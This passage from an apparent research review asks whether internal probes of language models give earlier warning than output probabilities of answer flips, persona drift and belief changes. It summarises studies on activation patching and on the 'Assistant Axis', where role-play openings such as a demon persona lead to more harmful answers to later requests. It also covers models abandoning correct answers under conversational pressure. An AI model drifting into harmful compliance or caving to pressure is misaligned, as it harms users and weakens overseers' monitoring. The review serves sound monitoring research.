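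They called a set sensitive if this log-probability fell by at least 0.5 nats, a threshold they had registered before training any probe. They then trained a probe to predict sensitivity from the model's representations before it answered. The probe had an AUROC of 0.760, meaning it scored a randomly chosen sensitive set higher than a randomly chosen stable one 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

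The probe did not clearly outperform a classifier trained on the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, which reached 0.727. When Mishra and colleagues scored both on the same resampled sets, the interval for the difference included zero. The probe looks more valuable beside a classifier that used only the words of the problem, which reached 0.651. Disabling four attention heads removed nearly all the sensitivity in 20 strongly sensitive sets. This shows that those heads contribute to the behaviour, but it doesn't test the direction that the probe read. The experiment also didn't vary context length, so it can't show whether the probe gives earlier warning.

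*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) compared a probe, which uses internal measurements, with output statistics at nine points in a model's written reasoning. Both were used to predict whether the reasoning would fail to reach a conclusion. The probe did better at eight of the nine points, by 0.035 AUROC on average. Its largest early advantage came after 50 tokens, when its AUROC was 0.615 and that of the output statistics was 0.541. But an AUROC of 0.615 is a weak warning, and the eight wins aren't independent because all nine comparisons used the same 200 cases.

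The study suggests that entropy after 50 tokens reflects uncertainty about the next token, which has little to do with whether the reasoning will eventually finish. That is a plausible reason why internal measures would help when the outcome is far off. When the outcome is the answer to a question the researcher can ask now, the output probabilities directly measure how likely the model currently is to give each answer.

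Even so, output probabilities could be better predictors. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a model's initial confidence barely predicted which answers would flip under pressure, with a median AUROC of 0.62. When answers flipped from right to wrong, the option being pushed started with an average probability of only 0.06 and rose by 0.79. Huang and Zhang found the largest effects on questions where models were undecided, but questions with unanimous answers still supplied about half the total effect in the most affected models. Both results rely on measurements taken before the pressure began, and log-odds measured after each turn of pressure might predict more.

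Some internal signals precede failures. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes to predict a change of answer. The probes gave a fairly clear signal after one follow-up prompt but a weak, fluctuating one after an adversarial prompt. In *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), the shape of a model's path through its representations distinguished failing from successful tasks before they ended. Using that signal to trigger extra reasoning raised success on τ-Bench, a test of AI agents, from 24.1% to 39.6%. The signal is therefore useful in practice, but a trigger based on output probabilities might have achieved some or all of the gain.

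### A circuit that grows with each example

Wessel's pattern task, run on Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, tests more directly what happens inside a model as examples accumulate. Earlier research had traced the task to a circuit with three groups of attention heads. At the third word of each example, abstraction heads encode which earlier word it repeats. At the end of the prompt, induction heads predict which of the two words in the new pattern should come next. Retrieval heads fetch that word.

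Causal mediation analysis measures how much each head contributes. Suppose a prompt contains the example "cat dog cat" and ends with "sun map", so that the right answer is "sun". A second prompt swaps the first two words of every pattern, giving "dog cat cat" and ending with "map sun". It follows the other rule, but the right answer is still "sun". The researcher saves one head's output from the first prompt and substitutes it for the same head's output in the second. If the head carries the rule "repeat the first word", the answer to the second prompt should move towards "map". The head's score is the change in

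logit("map") − logit("sun")

This kind of substitution, called activation patching, replaces selected activations and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. To find retrieval heads, Wessel kept the rule the same and swapped only the words in the new pattern.

All three models showed the circuit after one example. As examples were added, mostly the same heads ranked highest, and their contributions grew. On the second-word rule, the contribution of Gemma's strongest induction head rose from 0.9 with one example to 7.4 with ten. Llama followed a similar pattern, while the leading heads in Qwen changed rank more often.

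Wessel then copied the activations of all the circuit's heads from ten-shot prompts into shorter ones. These are the accuracies on the first-word rule:

| Model | 0 shots | 0 shots, patched | 1 shot | 1 shot, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 1% | 56% | 17% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 3% | 72% | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 0% | 44% | 27% | 96% |

Patching the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered Gemma's one-shot accuracy to 9%. Patching only the induction heads in Llama gave 83% one-shot accuracy, even when the ten-shot prompt contained entirely different words. Those heads therefore seem to carry the rule separately from the words. In Gemma and Qwen, the effect was weaker when the words differed.

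These results are only weak evidence of early warning. Gemma's accuracy had already risen from 1% with no examples to 17% with one, so the output had begun to change by the first circuit measurement. Wessel also calculated head scores only from pairs of prompts that the model had answered correctly. With one example, these are the unusual cases in which the circuit had already produced the right answer.

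Applying the same criterion to both curves doesn't show the internal measurement rising earlier either. Averaged over the two rules, the score of Gemma's strongest induction head was 1.4 at one shot, 2.7 at two, 5.8 at four and 9.0 at ten. By four shots it had completed 57% of that rise, while accuracy on the first-word rule had completed 93% of its rise. This doesn't prove that the circuit lags, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and so levels off early. Output log-odds have no such ceiling and would be a fairer comparison, but Wessel reports only that the average probability of the answer tracked accuracy in the patching experiments.

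Patching can't show that internal measurements change before the output does, because it also works when the prompt has no examples and therefore no information about the rule. With the same two words in the prompt, Gemma tended to repeat the first or the second depending on which ten-shot prompt supplied the activations. The experiment shows what the later layers can do with a strong signal, but not whether they were receiving one before the patch.

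### Representations that appear only when needed

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* that the timing of an internal change depends heavily on which token researchers measure. They gave Gemma 3 models question-and-answer examples of tasks such as finding antonyms, then copied the representation of the colon token just before the answer into a prompt with no examples. If the model could then do the task, the representation contained the information it needed.

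On 12 of 14 simple tasks, copied representations worked better when they were taken after more examples. Their accuracy remained a fairly stable fraction of ordinary accuracy with the same number of examples, so the two rose together. Copying at other formatting tokens, such as the "Q" before a question, usually achieved almost nothing. Yet after one full example, a simple classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from any of these tokens.

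A researcher who tracked only that classifier would see the internal change finish after one example, long before the model's accuracy stopped rising. The classifier's accuracy would then give no information about how much more the model would improve. The copied representation follows performance more closely, but it can fail to reflect real learning. On two counting tasks, the models improved substantially with more examples, but copied representations recovered less than half of the models' accuracy with 32 examples.

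Sweeps over context length should use the same token in the same format at every length. In a conversation, the most informative representation may not exist until someone asks the question. A researcher can append the question and read the representation just before the answer, but the same computation also gives the output log-odds. Both readings are then available at the same time, so any advantage of the internal measure must come from information that the log-odds don't contain.

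### The Assistant Axis

Monitoring an open-ended conversation is harder because nobody knows in advance which answer will change. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a general measure of how far a model has moved from its usual character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including bard, ghost and consultant, and collected 1,200 responses for each. After removing responses that weren't in character, they averaged the representations over all response tokens at a middle layer. The axis is

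v = average for the ordinary assistant − average for the fully played roles

A response's position is the dot product of its average representation with v. High values are typical of the ordinary assistant.

Simulated users then held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed close to their usual position when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. These results may not hold in longer conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured behaviour in long coding sessions and found substantial changes of character in some of the 23 models it tested.

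Lu and colleagues linked position to later behaviour by asking models to play a role and answer a harmless question, then sending one of 440 harmful requests. They did this with 2,750 different openings. Position during the first response correlated with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn at 0.39 to 0.52, which explains at most about a quarter of the variation. Responses near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. At the other end, the rate depended heavily on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

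The axis gives a warning one turn ahead, but the warning comes from a response the user can already read. A classifier that reads the first response might detect the demon just as well. The correlation also comes from comparing many openings, not from following one conversation as it changes. In the longer conversations, the content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in position on the axis. A reading from one turn may therefore be a poor predictor of the next if the user changes the subject.

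The causal evidence is stronger. To limit drift, Lu and colleagues updated each representation h as follows:

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

When v has length 1, this raises any position below τ to τ and leaves the others unchanged. Applying it across several layers in Qwen and Llama reduced harmful responses to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. Changes along the axis can therefore affect behaviour, even if the axis turns out to give no earlier warning than the text.

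### Stated beliefs and tool choices

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the positions models state with the tools they choose. Models stated their positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions, debated another model for ten rounds, and then stated their positions again. They were also given tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position, as choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. The table shows how often each model's position changed after a debate.

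| Model | Stated belief | Tool choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% |

When Geng and colleagues varied the length of one-sided persuasion from two to ten rounds, the stated beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude changed early, while their tool choices kept changing as the conversation grew longer. A change in stated beliefs could therefore be an early sign of a change in behavior, and detecting it requires no access to the model's internals.

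The order might also reflect two different thresholds. If a stated belief started at log-odds of −6 and the matching tool choice at −8, the same evidence would change the belief first, even if the belief did not cause the choice. Claude's tool choices changed more often overall than its stated beliefs, so monitoring only its statements would probably have missed some changes. Measuring the log-odds of both outputs after every round would show whether they move together.

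### Internal changes without behavioural effects

A measure that often moves when behaviour stays the same will give many false alarms. In the debates that Simhi and colleagues studied, a model's score along the direction for agreement switched between rising and falling at 54–71% of turns, compared with about 67% for a series of independent random numbers. Actual changes of opinion were much less common, so a rule based on the direction of movement would have been useless for a single conversation. The trend was clearer when averaged across conversations, and in most cases the same trend appeared in conversations left out of the fit.

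In the same debates, the lag between a change of opinion and the matching change in the representations is uncertain. This is because the researchers trained the classifier only on turns before the first change of opinion, so its later readings came from situations unlike its training data. The models also used more hedging phrases after switching, so their text may have shown some of the same reluctance even though their stated choice did not.

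Other changes inside a model can be large and consistent without affecting a particular behaviour. Models formed an accurate map of a graph in a user's message but then struggled to use it. Gemma's factuality margin on general questions shrank after the self-criticism, while its answers remained correct. Such a change could be a false alarm or a sign that the answer has become easier to overturn. Giving the model the same standard argument after each context would distinguish between these possibilities. If answers flip more often where the internal measure has moved, even among contexts with equal output log-odds, the measure has detected a real vulnerability.

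### Which studies pass which tests

| Study | Compared with output probabilities | Lead under a fixed onset rule | False alarms | Tested on held-out data | Causal check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | yes, roughly a tie | no | partly, through AUROC | yes | yes, for attention heads |
| Wessel | no | no | no | partly | yes |
| Li and colleagues | no, only accuracy | no | no | yes | yes |
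| Lu and colleagues | no | no, only a one-turn correlation | partly | partly, new requests but the same roles | yes |
| Simhi and colleagues | no, only stated choices | no, a lag | no, but frequent reversals | yes | no |
| Geng and colleagues | no internal measure | – | – | – | – |

None of these studies shows an internal measure giving earlier warning than output log-odds as context grows. This is mostly because they were designed to answer other questions, so they are not evidence that no such warning exists. The tie in Mishra and colleagues' experiment is more informative, but it covers only one model and one kind of problem.

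Researchers could run the missing comparison on Wessel's task with little extra work, because the head scores already use the logits of both candidate answers. They could record the difference between those logits after every example, on every prompt. Including the prompts that the model answers wrongly would remove the selection problem and show whether the circuit strengthens on a prompt before the output log-odds begin to rise.
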